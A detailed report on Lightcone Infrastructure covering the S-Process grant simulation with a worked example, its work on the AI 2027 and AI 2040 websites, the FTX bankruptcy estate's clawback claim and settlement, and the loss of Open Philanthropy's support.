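Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, developed the S-Process with Jaan Tallinn and Habryka, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for simulation. In 2019 the participants ran their simulations on a spreadsheet, according to the fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement*. Lightcone later wrote an app to run them.

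For each round the funders agree on six evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. The recommenders look through the applications, declare any conflicts of interest, vote on the applications at their first meeting, and divide up the work of investigating the applicants. A recommender with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but stays out of the discussion and can't give the applicant money.

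Each evaluator then enters into the app how valuable it would be to give each applicant successive amounts of money. These values normally fall as an applicant receives more, because its first $100,000 might pay its only employee and its fifth $100,000 might pay for a nicer office. The app gives each evaluator a share of a simulated budget and spends it wherever that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good.

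The funders also enter numbers, but theirs describe the value of giving more money to each evaluator. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes this as a way to simulate different choices about whom to trust. Over several meetings, the evaluators compare reasons and change their numbers, and the app recalculates the grants. The funders make the final decisions and can also make grants the process didn't recommend.

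### An example with three applicants

Suppose a funder has $600,000 to give away, and two evaluators, Priya and Tom, are considering a laboratory, a training course and a newsletter. They rate each successive $100,000 like this:

| Evaluator and applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, laboratory | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Priya, course | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Priya, newsletter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
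| Tom, laboratory | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Tom, course | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Tom, newsletter | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The real app works in much smaller steps, but here Priya and Tom take turns spending $100,000 at a time, starting with Priya. She gives her first $100,000 to the laboratory (worth 10 to her), and Tom gives his to the newsletter (9). A second grant to the laboratory is now worth 6 to Priya and a first grant to the course is worth 5, so she chooses the laboratory again. Tom starts funding the course (6). Priya adds to it (4), because a third grant to the laboratory is worth only 2 to her. Tom spends the last $100,000 on the course as well (2). If both evaluators had to approve every grant, the newsletter would have received nothing.

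Now suppose the funder trusts Priya more. It values each successive $100,000 given to Priya at 10, 9, 7, 5 and 2, and each given to Tom at 8, 6 and 3. The six highest values are 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, so Priya gets $400,000 to spend and Tom gets $200,000. If they spend it in that order, the laboratory gets $100,000 more and the course gets $100,000 less.

Priya then tells Tom she has learned that the newsletter already has enough money for the year, so he cuts his rating for its first $100,000 from 9 to 1. When the app runs again with the same shares, the money Tom had given the newsletter goes to the course.

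| Run | Laboratory | Course | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Funder trusts Priya more | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| After the discussion | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |

Tom gains nothing by multiplying all his numbers by ten, because the app compares them only with one another. In a committee that averages scores, the same trick would let him outweigh Priya.

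He can still game the process in other ways, though. If he expects Priya to pay for the course anyway, he can pretend not to care about it and spend his share on something she dislikes. The meetings make this harder, because he has to explain his numbers to her. A more basic weakness is that an enthusiast may be wrong. If Tom's favourite project is harmful and Priya knows it, her rating of zero doesn't stop him from funding it. She would have to persuade him or the funder. (In 2019 the participants apparently had some power of veto as well.)

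### Are the grants any better?

Lightcone Infrastructure told donors in late 2024 that funders had used the S-Process to distribute more than $100 million over the previous five years. SFF was the main user. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and Lightcone's own programme, Lightspeed Grants, also used it. Habryka's Manifund proposal from the same year put the total for five years at "over $80M". Both totals come from Lightcone and may cover slightly different dates or funders.

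Habryka's best guess is that the process about doubled the cost-effectiveness of this money, and he is more confident that it added at least 20 to 30%. On $100 million, a 20 to 30% improvement would do as much good as another $20 million to $30 million of ordinary grants, and a doubling would do as much as another $100 million. His only support for these numbers is a footnote joking that he has a "truly marvelous proof" that the margin is too small to contain, a reference to Pierre de Fermat's note about his famous theorem, for which Fermat left no proof.

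SFF could test whether the app improves its grants by giving the same applications to two groups of evaluators, one using the app and the other voting in the usual way, and asking independent reviewers several years later which grants turned out better. It could also look back at projects that only one evaluator wanted to fund, since an ordinary committee would most likely have refused these. Nobody seems to have published either study. SFF has kept using the process for years, which suggests that Tallinn finds it useful, but he helped invent it and so is not an independent judge.

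Lightcone would deserve only part of the credit for any proven improvement. Critch and Tallinn also helped develop the method, and Tallinn could have chosen six good advisers and listened to them without any software. The app may have added much less than 20% to the judgement of the people using it.

### Lightspeed Grants and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund

Lightcone supplied the tool for SFF but did not run the programme. In 2023 it organised its own funding round, Lightspeed Grants, and distributed about $8 million. (The late-2024 appeal dates the round to "earlier this year", but Lightcone had already described it as under way in mid-2023.) Habryka thought Lightspeed Grants could eventually give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

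The work didn't get that far, partly because nobody was paying for it. Habryka thought it would look corrupt for Lightcone to apply to a fund that it ran. His other funders, apart from SFF, were less interested in grantmaking tools than in Lightcone's other work. He had also spent 10 to 20% of his time for five years helping manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, so Lightcone had never applied there. SFF's rule on close ties also kept many of its evaluators from recommending money for Lightcone. In 2025 Lightcone did less work on grantmaking than in earlier years.

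Lightcone did take on the AI Risk Mitigation Fund as a programme that year, though Caleb Parikh kept much of the leadership. Members of the Long-Term Future Fund had founded it in 2024 to concentrate on catastrophic risks from AI. Lightcone also became the fiscal sponsor of a few other projects, as CFAR had once been for Lightcone. The projects received about $1 million in donations in 2025, and Lightcone charged them nothing. Sponsors usually take 6 to 12%, so this saved the projects $60,000 to $120,000.

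At the end of 2025 Habryka expected much more money to arrive. He put the chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026 at about 35%, and expected some other large sale of employees' shares if it didn't. Anthropic had promised to match its early employees' charitable donations three to one. He would not have been surprised if these employees tried to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $20 billion a year by the end of 2027, but he guessed that only half would go out, because programmes that can spend so much take time to set up.

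Habryka admitted that his group was an odd choice to distribute AI company employees' money because it was so hostile to those companies, but he saw nobody else preparing to do the work who he thought would do it well. He wanted many funders to be able to see the same applicants, choose advisers, and agree on what share of each project each funder should pay. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, carries out much of this plan. Its organisers expected to distribute $20 million in the first round.

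### AI 2027

The best-known website Lightcone has worked on is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. It follows the development of AI month by month until humans lose control of it, and has a second ending in which people slow down. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits Lightcone as a collaborator on the website.

By Lightcone's figures, the site had about 5 million users and 10 million page views in 2025. It had more users than LessWrong that year but fewer than half as many page views, though AI agents may have inflated both sites' statistics. Visitors spent 745,423 hours on the site before the year was over, or about nine minutes each. Reading the scenario takes much longer than that, so most visitors can't have finished it, unless the count includes AI agents.

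Many others came across *AI 2027* second-hand. The two most popular YouTube videos about it had about 9 million and 4 million views, and hundreds of news stories in more than a dozen languages covered it. Habryka estimates that around 100 million people read or watched something about it. The two videos account for at most 13% of that, since some people may have watched both. Most of his estimate therefore depends on smaller items that are hard to add up. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that millions had read the scenario, including US vice president JD Vance.

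The AI Futures Project was short of money and paid Lightcone about $100,000, less than Lightcone spent on salaries for the work. Habryka puts the cost of the whole project, for both organisations, at about $750,000. He estimates that advertisers would have paid about $20 million to bring the same number of clicks to the site.

He disagrees with parts of what he helped to publish. He thinks the scenario's dates are too early, that its happier ending is "hilariously over-optimistic" about alignment, and that some of the forecasting models behind it confused even the people who wrote them. He guesses that the attention did more good than harm, but says this is far from obvious. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, gives it more credit as a forecast, and wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it had predicted how quickly AI coding agents would take over in early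 2026.

### Who deserves the credit

Habryka gives Lightcone about 30% of the credit for the impact of *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures team and Alexander the other 70%. The AI Futures team's own estimate for Lightcone is closer to 15%. Habryka argues that the design greatly increased how many people saw the scenario, and that no other team could have done the job as well. He cites the many groups that later asked Lightcone for similar websites. Those requests show that people admired the site, but not that a plainer one would have reached fewer readers, given that a former OpenAI researcher and a very popular blogger were behind the scenario.

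If 30% of the impact would have disappeared without Lightcone, its work raised the impact from 70 to 100, an increase of 43%. If 15% would have disappeared, the increase would be 18%.

But the two sides might agree about this, and the gap between their percentages could come entirely from how they divide credit. By the same test the writers deserve 100%, because without the scenario there would have been nothing to put on the website, so the shares add up to 130%. A common fix is to split the extra impact equally between the two parties, since both were necessary for it. If Lightcone's work added 30 of the 100 points, it gets 15 and the writers get 85, which is the AI Futures team's figure. That may be a coincidence, since neither figure comes with a published calculation.

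Habryka's guess about another website suggests that he doesn't split the extra impact equally. He thinks that Lightcone increased the impact of *Deciding to Win* by 60 to 70% and would "naively" deserve about 35% of the credit. By that estimate, 38 to 41% of the total impact depended on Lightcone (0.6/1.6 to 0.7/1.7), and an equal split would give Lightcone 19 to 21% of the credit.

Nobody in this dispute is a disinterested judge. Kokotajlo is one of Lightcone's trustees and donors, and Alexander gave it $100,000 in 2023.

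### The book and the Democrats' report

Lightcone had a smaller part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It worked with MIRI on the launch, built the website and made marketing materials. It also tried without success to get the publisher to change what Habryka calls a "horrible" cover. The website answers common questions and objections at greater length than the book could. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Habryka says the branding helped. If forced to name a number, he would claim about 7% of the credit. A small share seems right, since buyers have usually heard of a book before they see its website.

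*Deciding to Win*, by Simon Bazelon, Lauren Harper Pope and Liam Kerr, appeared on 27 October 2025. It argues that Democrats should moderate on many issues and pay more attention to what voters want. Lightcone had one week to build the website, and its staff worked through about three nights. Habryka thinks *Deciding to Win* would otherwise have been an embedded PDF, which is almost unreadable on a phone.

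Habryka admits that this was a strange job for Lightcone. He usually avoids party politics because he regards most reports of this kind as propaganda that only increases polarisation, but he thinks humanity's future depends to an uncomfortable degree on how well the United States governs itself. US law also bars a 501(c)(3) charity from campaigning for candidates. Habryka believes Lightcone complied with the rules because it charged the market rate and did no work on the content. The report's team asked him to state that it had hired Lightcone only for its ability to build a good website quickly, and that this implied no support for Lightcone's other activities or philosophical views.

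| Website | Reported reach | Payment to Lightcone | Credit Habryka claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 5 million users, 10 million page views in 2025 | About $100,000, below cost | 30% |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Bestselling book; no total for the site | Below the market rate | 7% |
| *Deciding to Win* | Millions of views on social media; wide press coverage | Market rate | About 35% |

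### The 2026 sequel

*AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027* that Lightcone's donation page had promised, came out on 9 July 2026. The AI Futures Project presents the new scenario as a recommendation, whereas the first was a forecast. In the story, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures team had spent most of its time on the project for a year. A Lightcone staff member worked on it for many months and said two colleagues had worked on it even longer, so it was probably one of Lightcone's largest projects of the year.

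The same staff member called the plan a tremendous contribution to AI policy but not the best one available. They would prefer to heavily restrict the supply of computer chips instead of building many more data centres, and thought this might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. On LessWrong, readers argued mainly about the plan's demand that AI companies publish all their research. One feared someone would use the published methods to build a dangerous system on modest hardware. Another thought openness was hard to combine with protecting AI systems from hackers. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found the politics unconvincing because the story leaves out the possibility that the US government might take over the AI companies.

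A few comments were about Lightcone's side of the work. The site shows charts that change as the reader moves through the story. The announcement advised people to use a computer because the experience on a phone was much worse. One reader thought the chart's "employment rate" and the unemployment rate should add up to 100%, and couldn't understand why the employment rate was only 62%. The reader hadn't realised that clicking the words would show the definition. Another pointed out that a menu covered some of the text on the supplementary pages.

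The sequel quickly attracted attention from people who follow AI policy. Semafor interviewed Kokotajlo and reported that supporters of faster AI development were already attacking the idea. In an interview for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, asked him why he had already changed his estimate of how likely governments were to adopt the plan. On 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project. He was already well known, so the new website can't have had much to do with the invitation. Lightcone doesn't seem to have published how many people have read *AI 2040* or what it was paid for the work.

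## The FTX money and the bankruptcy estate's claim

Lightcone's growth in 2022 depended heavily on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The FTX Foundation, the exchange's charity, encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. By its own account, Lightcone was then spending about $8 million a year, and FTX's 2022 grants totaled almost half that.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues had spent customers' deposits on houses, jets, investments, and political and charitable donations. The administrators who took over the company (the bankruptcy estate) then tried to recover money for the people FTX owed. Their claim against Lightcone is part of the main FTX case, number 22-11068 in the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware.

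### What Lightcone received

In its complaint, the estate listed payments on six dates in 2022. The amounts below come from the complaint and from *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* (2024), a summary of the filings by the cryptocurrency news site Protos.

| Date in 2022 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | $2,000,000 | Grant |
| 8 July and 20 September | About $400,000 in all | Further payments to CFAR |
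| 13 July | $500,000 | Deposit for the Rose Garden Inn |
| 18 August | $500,000 | Deposit for the Rose Garden Inn |
| 3 October | $1,500,000, in ten transfers | "General Support for Lightcone" |
| Total | About $4.9 million | |

The $400,000 is an inference. Protos reports 14 transfers after March, worth $2.9 million in all. The October grant and the two halves of the deposit account for 12 of them and $2.5 million, so the other two must have carried the remaining $400,000. The overall total also fits the "roughly $5 million" in Lever (2024), *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations*.

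Habryka gives almost the same figures, about $4 million in grants and $1 million for the deposit. FTX paid CFAR, which was still Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, but by his count nearly all the money was for Lightcone. He says most of it went to the Berkeley offices, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

The estate called the deposit a loan that Lightcone should have repaid when it arranged the financing for the hotel, and found no record of repayment. Habryka replied that Lightcone never had the money. FTX had sent it to a title company, which holds a buyer's deposit until a sale is complete. When the title company tried to return the deposit after the sale, FTX had collapsed and nobody was answering at North Dimension, the FTX company that had sent it. In June 2024, 19 months after the sale, Habryka believed that the title company still had the money.

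He also said that Lightcone had used no FTX funds to buy Lighthaven. This seems right in a narrow sense, because Tallinn's $20 million loan covered the whole price. But the deposit helped secure the deal, and the estate suspected that much of the October grant had gone into the purchase and renovation too.

The timing partly supports that suspicion. The October grant arrived 39 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The Berkeley offices cost about $190,000 a month including staff time, so $1.5 million would have paid for nearly eight months of them. Yet Habryka says Lightcone had spent or promised almost all the grant money by the collapse, and had run out completely by early 2023, after paying the renovation bills. Money from different donors is hard to separate once it is in the same account. The FTX grant probably helped with the renovation, if only by covering costs that Lightcone would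 otherwise have paid from other grants.

### How a clawback works

Suppose a company owes its customers $100 million and has only $60 million. If it closes now, each customer gets 60 cents for every dollar owed. If it first gives $6 million to charity, each gets 54 cents. American bankruptcy law lets the estate undo some payments of this kind, because a company that makes a donation when it can't pay its debts is in effect giving away its creditors' money.

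The estate sued Lightcone under section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, which deals with fraudulent transfers. The best-known rule for recovering payments, section 547, deals with preferences, which are payments that favour one creditor over the others. It often lets an estate recover money that a company paid on an old debt in the 90 days before bankruptcy while other bills went unpaid. The period is a year if the creditor is an insider, such as a director. The estate didn't use this rule against Lightcone because a gift doesn't pay off a debt.

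That name is misleading, since the recipient may have done nothing wrong. Under section 548, the estate can recover a payment by showing that the company made it intending to "hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. It can also recover a payment, whatever anyone intended, by showing that the company got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent at the time or became insolvent by paying.

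Section 548 covers transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy. Section 544 also lets the estate use state law, which in Delaware generally covers the previous four years. FTX made all its payments to Lightcone in about the eight months before it filed, well inside both limits.

A recipient who acted in good faith has a defence, but only to the extent that it gave the bankrupt company something of value. A caterer who innocently sold FTX $50,000 worth of lunches can keep the $50,000. Lightcone, like other charities, had used its money to benefit people other than the donor. It had provided desks to AI researchers and a website to its readers, and had not provided either to FTX's customers.

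Under section 550, a court can order the recipient of a payment to pay back its value even if the recipient has already spent the money. The estate can also sue whoever a payment was meant to benefit, so it could claim the hotel deposit from Lightcone even though the money had gone to a title company.

Congress made an exception for charities in 1998, after courts had ordered churches to return donations. The exception protects gifts from individuals, generally up to 15% of the giver's income for the year, against claims that the giver got nothing in return. It doesn't cover gifts from companies. Habryka thought extending it to companies and foundations would be a substantial improvement, and said several judges had asked Congress to protect nonprofits better.

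A commenter on the EA Forum who knew bankruptcy law well doubted that this would have helped Lightcone. The exception doesn't apply when the donor meant to defraud its creditors, which is what the estate accused FTX of. A limit based on profits would have protected nothing, because FTX reported large tax losses. A much shorter look-back period for charities would tempt owners who saw that their company was going to collapse to give its money away. The commenter suggested that protection for large corporate gifts might instead depend on whether the donor had passed a proper audit, since otherwise creditors would bear the risk of charities accepting money from unsound donors.

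### The silence, the offer and the lawsuit

The estate said CFAR had ignored its messages for months in 2023. On 23 October, the estate asked the court to let it examine the charity's records (Keely 2023, *FTX Seeks Records From Effective Altruism-Tied Org In Ch. 11*). By the estate's account, CFAR replied only after that.

Habryka accepts that he left some of the messages unanswered. Everyone he asked told him to hire a lawyer before talking to the estate, and he spent several months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers. He recalls that all of them advised him to wait, because the estate might not yet be able to settle and would use anything he told it against him. He has since called the silence "kind of a mistake". He also thinks following a lawyer's advice is a bad excuse for behaving immorally, though he doesn't feel very guilty about how he made this decision.

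Before the lawsuit, Lightcone offered to settle for about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it had. The offer was worth 17.5 cents for each dollar of the grants. Habryka says the offer was more than Lightcone had left unspent and uncommitted when FTX collapsed, and that the estate refused it without making a counter-offer.

The commenter who had discussed the 1998 exception pointed out that Lightcone's bank balance might not have been the right measure. The estate also had claims against CFAR and the company that had bought the hotel. If accepting the $700,000 meant giving those up, the estate had good reason to refuse. Habryka said he couldn't discuss this without risking the confidentiality of his legal advice.

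The estate sued CFAR and the two Lightcone companies on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor also lists the FTX Foundation as a defendant. On 21 June the parties agreed to give Lightcone's side more time to respond.

That summer CFAR asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the donations had never belonged to the bankrupt companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Donation Clawback Lawsuit Must Be Tossed, Nonprofit Says*. The argument had some basis, because the estate can recover only the property of companies in the bankruptcy, and the FTX Foundation wasn't one of them.

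Lightcone settled before the outcome was clear, but the court later considered a similar argument from another charity. Goodly Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI, had received $685,000 in 2022. In February 2026, Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware let the main claims go ahead in her *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. The trust that had taken over from the estate said that Bankman-Fried's group controlled the foundation, funded it mainly with customers' money, and moved each donation from the bankrupt companies through the foundation to Goodly on the same day. She found these allegations enough to treat the money as the companies' own.

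She also accepted that the donations could have been part of the fraud. They made Bankman-Fried look like a philanthropist, which helped him hide the theft and attract more investment.

The judge dismissed only the unjust enrichment claim, because the trust had alleged nothing to suggest that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong. Goodly still faced a claim for all the money. At this early stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the trust would still have had to prove them at trial. The complaint in CFAR's case may also have differed in ways that mattered. Even so, the ruling suggests that Lightcone would probably not have escaped with the argument CFAR made in 2024.

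### The settlement and Tallinn's advance

The two sides had settled by the end of November 2024, when Lightcone told donors that it had paid the estate $1.7 million. That is about 35% of the $4.9 million the estate wanted, and about 44% of the $3.9 million in grants. Lightcone called it "around half" of the money it had received, a slight overstatement. Lightcone is the only public source for the amount, and neither side seems to have said what happened to the hotel deposit.

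The lawyers cost another 15% of the FTX grants, or about $600,000. After the settlement and the fees, Lightcone had the use of about $1.6 million of the grants. The defence also took most of Habryka's energy for a year. If the estate had accepted the $700,000, Lightcone would have paid $1 million less and avoided some of the fees.

Lightcone couldn't pay $1.7 million itself. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, the parent of the fund that recommends his grants, provided all of it as an advance on future donations. Whenever the fund recommends a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay only half, until he has withheld a total of $1.29 million.

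If R is the total that evaluators must recommend before this ends, then

R / 2 = $1.29 million, so R = $2.58 million

Lightcone would receive half of that $2.58 million. If evaluators recommended $860,000 a year, the arrangement would last three years. Lightcone doesn't mention any interest or deadline. If the evaluators stopped recommending money for Lightcone, Tallinn would have nothing to withhold, so he took a risk that an ordinary lender would avoid.

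The two sums differ by $410,000, which Tallinn's side in effect gave to Lightcone. Without giving a breakdown, Habryka attributes the difference to "complicated dynamics in the settlement negotiations" and says Tallinn came to think it was fairer to withhold the smaller amount.

The S-Process makes it harder to say who bears the cost. Suppose an evaluator thinks that Lightcone should get $500,000. Because Tallinn will pay only half of the recommended amount, the evaluator could recommend $1 million. Lightcone would then lose nothing, and other applicants would have $500,000 less to share in that round. If evaluators ignore the deduction, Lightcone alone bears the cost of the advance, and its income from its largest institutional funder falls by half.

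### Should Lightcone have returned the money unasked?

In June 2024, after the Guardian had reported the lawsuit, a reader on the EA Forum asked Habryka why he hadn't given the money back. The reader found this strange because Habryka had often written about the harm effective altruists might have done by supporting Bankman-Fried, and Bankman-Fried might have stolen the money.

Habryka answered that by the time the fraud was known, Lightcone had spent the money or promised it in contracts. It was in debt until about the third quarter of 2023. That year he tried to raise money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined to contribute, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. He says he would probably have returned the funds if he could have.

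This is a good answer for most of the money but a weaker one for the October grant. Lightcone had held that money for less than six weeks when FTX failed, and by Habryka's account some of its funds were still uncommitted. It could have publicly set those aside to hand over once the estate was ready. Paying immediately would have been riskier, because without a settlement the estate could have accepted the money and still sued for the rest. A public promise would also have made the silence of 2023 look less like evasion.

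Returning money that a charity has already spent is harder, because someone else has to supply it. A donor who gave Lightcone $1 million to repay the estate would in effect be giving it to FTX's creditors, and might reasonably prefer to fund future work on AI risk. The commenter on bankruptcy law countered that the charity had got some use out of the money, though perhaps not its full value, while the victims had got nothing. On that view, charities should give back a meaningful share even when they acted innocently. A settlement of 44% fits that view reasonably well, though Lightcone agreed to it only after a lawsuit.

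The creditors' losses were smaller than people expected in 2022. In October 2024 the court approved a plan that promised most customers more than their accounts had been worth when FTX filed for bankruptcy, although those who had held bitcoin missed a large rise in its price. In hindsight this makes the moral debt seem smaller, but it can't justify the choices Lightcone made in 2023, when nobody knew how much customers would get.

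Effective Ventures shows what full repayment looked like. It was the charity group that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose grant had helped to start the new LessWrong. Habryka himself drew the EA Forum's attention to its settlement in late 2023, as something that anyone at risk of a clawback should know about. The American branch agreed to pay $22.5 million, all that it had received from FTX in 2022. With the British branch, the total came to $26,786,503. (Habryka first wrote that Effective Ventures had filed the motion to approve the deal. In fact the FTX companies filed it, as is usual.)

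| | Effective Ventures (US) | Lightcone |
|---|---|---|
| Received in 2022 | $22.5 million | $4.9 million, including the deposit |
| Paid to the estate | $22.5 million | $1.7 million |
| Share of the 2022 money | 100% | About 35%, or 44% of the grants alone |
| Sued first? | No | Yes |

In return, the estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million that the American branch had received in 2018 and 2019. One forum user thought the estate would have had trouble recovering the 2018 money, because those payments were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy and it was less clear that the company had been insolvent in 2018. The same user guessed that Effective Ventures had no real defence for keeping the 2022 money, or decided that fighting in court would look too bad. So the repayment isn't a clear example of a charity returning money unasked either.

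The estate thought it would cost too much to pursue many of the groups that Effective Ventures had passed money on to, but it still pursued some smaller recipients. On 8 November 2024, the day it sued Goodly Labs, it filed a claim for $571,000 against Spartz Philanthropies, the organisation behind Nonlinear, according to OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Spartz Philanthropies* (2024).

Effective Ventures could repay everything mainly because someone else provided the money. It told donors that it had already secured the funds, and that neither new donations nor its projects' budgets would go towards the settlement. Habryka guessed that the money came from Open Philanthropy, which had turned down his own request.

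## The loss of Open Philanthropy's support and the turn to individual donors

Lightcone was still fighting the FTX estate's lawsuit in 2024 when it lost a second large funder, Open Philanthropy. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding* reports that Open Philanthropy gave more than $8 million over several years, a figure read from a chart of Lightcone's donations. Lightcone's income from all donors peaked at over $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grants helped pay for LessWrong, the Berkeley offices and part of the Lighthaven renovation.

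Habryka says that Open Philanthropy had already stopped funding everything Lightcone did except LessWrong, and that this was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants.

### Good Ventures leaves some areas

On 14 June 2024, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, announced on the EA Forum that Good Ventures was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" (Berger 2024, *An update from Good Ventures*). He apologised to the grantees. Good Ventures wrote that it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one field it funded.

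ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of tax filings, lists expenses of $377 million for 2024. Five percent of that is about $19 million, though the ceiling would be higher if the couple also gave by other routes. Lightcone normally needs about $2 million a year from donors, roughly 0.5% of the foundation's expenses, so a change that was minor for the funder caused a crisis at Lightcone.

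Good Ventures said that it had expanded into too many fields and that each one took up its leaders' time. It wanted to concentrate on work in which they felt "more bought in". It also said that the decision was "not reflective of the value of" the grantees' work and that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good. Pollock called this "classic PR speak".

Nobody published a list of the abandoned areas. Berger mentioned only research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, a new area that Good Ventures had decided not to enter. Forum users also named the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Lightcone Infrastructure named its own area in its appeal that winter, telling donors that Good Ventures would no longer fund projects that did almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work.

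Habryka says that most of the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI safety still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. Eli Rose, who had handled several of the grants, partly confirmed this in the comments on the appeal. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety and would probably remain so. But Good Ventures had acted before his team decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give, and he wasn't sure what they would have decided.

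### What Moskovitz said

Moskovitz explained himself further in the comments on Berger's post. (The forum no longer shows his name on them, but people replied to him as Dustin.) Habryka had guessed that he and Tuna wanted to avoid projects that might hurt their reputation, or that were "weird" in ways that could have downsides for them. Moskovitz first called this basically right and added that such projects also had downsides for effective altruism as a whole. He later took the remark back because readers kept reducing it to public relations, which he called an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He said that each funding area also took energy and attention and caused stress, and that he had less capacity for these than he had money.

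Moskovitz's example was a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city disliked him for supporting Boudin. A public correction helped only a little. For the same reason, he doubted that he could avoid blame by giving a large sum to an independent group and letting it fund the unusual projects. He had once suggested this, and his team had told him that critics would still hold him responsible.

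Moskovitz was blunter about the rationalists. Many of them try to judge an idea separately from its associations and the person who holds it, which they call decoupling. He thought this made room for people with fringe opinions, even at events that other groups ran. He no longer wanted to wake up to "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed only to discover I paid for the platform".

One user thought this referred to Richard Hanania's appearance at Manifest and replied that Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one. Good Ventures had told the affected grantees about its decision before 14 June, so that month's argument about Manifest's speakers probably came too late to cause it. The argument may have made Moskovitz less willing to reconsider.

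Habryka thought it extreme to exclude a whole community instead of judging each project by its effect on the risks from AI, which both men wanted to reduce. He also argued that unusual research on the far future had helped attract other large donors, including Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Jed McCaleb of Ripple. If the movement became more conventional, it might lose people like them. Moskovitz replied that he had first tried to choose case by case but couldn't tell in advance which grants he would regret. He didn't have time to get to know everyone, and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choice to its staff.

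That is a coherent reason for a broad ban, but it is hard to reconcile with Good Ventures' assurance about the value of the work. Someone who has often disliked the results of grants has formed some view of what the grants are worth. Habryka's statement to donors that funders had left for reasons "mostly orthogonal to cost-effectiveness" has a similar weakness. Open Philanthropy's staff may have thought highly of LessWrong, but Moskovitz counted the trouble that came with the rationalists against the value of funding them.

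Relations were already strained. In the same thread, Habryka called Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' grants, taken together, "quite bad for the world". He also blamed Open Philanthropy for the shortage of other funders, since it had declined to pay for his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software and had discouraged him from doing it. Moskovitz agreed that the field depended too much on his money and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. But he didn't think this obliged him to keep paying for work he didn't believe in.

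### The partial reversal of 2025

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider grants for research on the moral status of AI systems, for more kinds of AI policy work on the political right, and for a few smaller areas such as macrostrategy, the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future. Habryka had wanted to support similar work at Lighthaven with his successor to the Future of Humanity Institute. But the announcement didn't mention building the rationalist community, and in December Habryka wrote that the grantmaker, by then called Coefficient Giving, still seemed to have "some kind of blacklist" that covered Lightcone.

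Coefficient Giving could in principle recommend Lightcone to another donor. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the rate of spending its founders wanted, and that the organisation had begun putting more effort into advising other donors. Habryka had doubted in 2024 that this would help groups like his. He expected the staff to go on protecting Moskovitz's reputation whoever was paying, and thought a large new donor would do better to hire some of them away. Moskovitz disagreed, saying that he didn't obstruct Open Philanthropy's other donors and would be happy to leave its board.

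### Why the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't fill the gap

The Survival and Flourishing Fund continued to support Lightcone, but its rules limit how much it can give. By Lightcone's account, about half of the evaluators in a typical round have had to recuse themselves from Lightcone's application, because the fund is strict about conflicts of interest and often recruits friends of Lightcone's staff. Tallinn also withholds half of whatever the remaining evaluators recommend, to recover his advance for the FTX settlement.

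Suppose a round has six evaluators, each of whom would give Lightcone $200,000 if free to judge it. Together they would recommend $1.2 million. If three of them have conflicts, the recommendation falls to $600,000, and Lightcone receives $300,000, a quarter of the original sum. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the remaining evaluators know that their colleagues can't contribute and may increase their own amounts. The rule also has a good purpose, since the friends who stand aside would probably have been generous for the wrong reasons.

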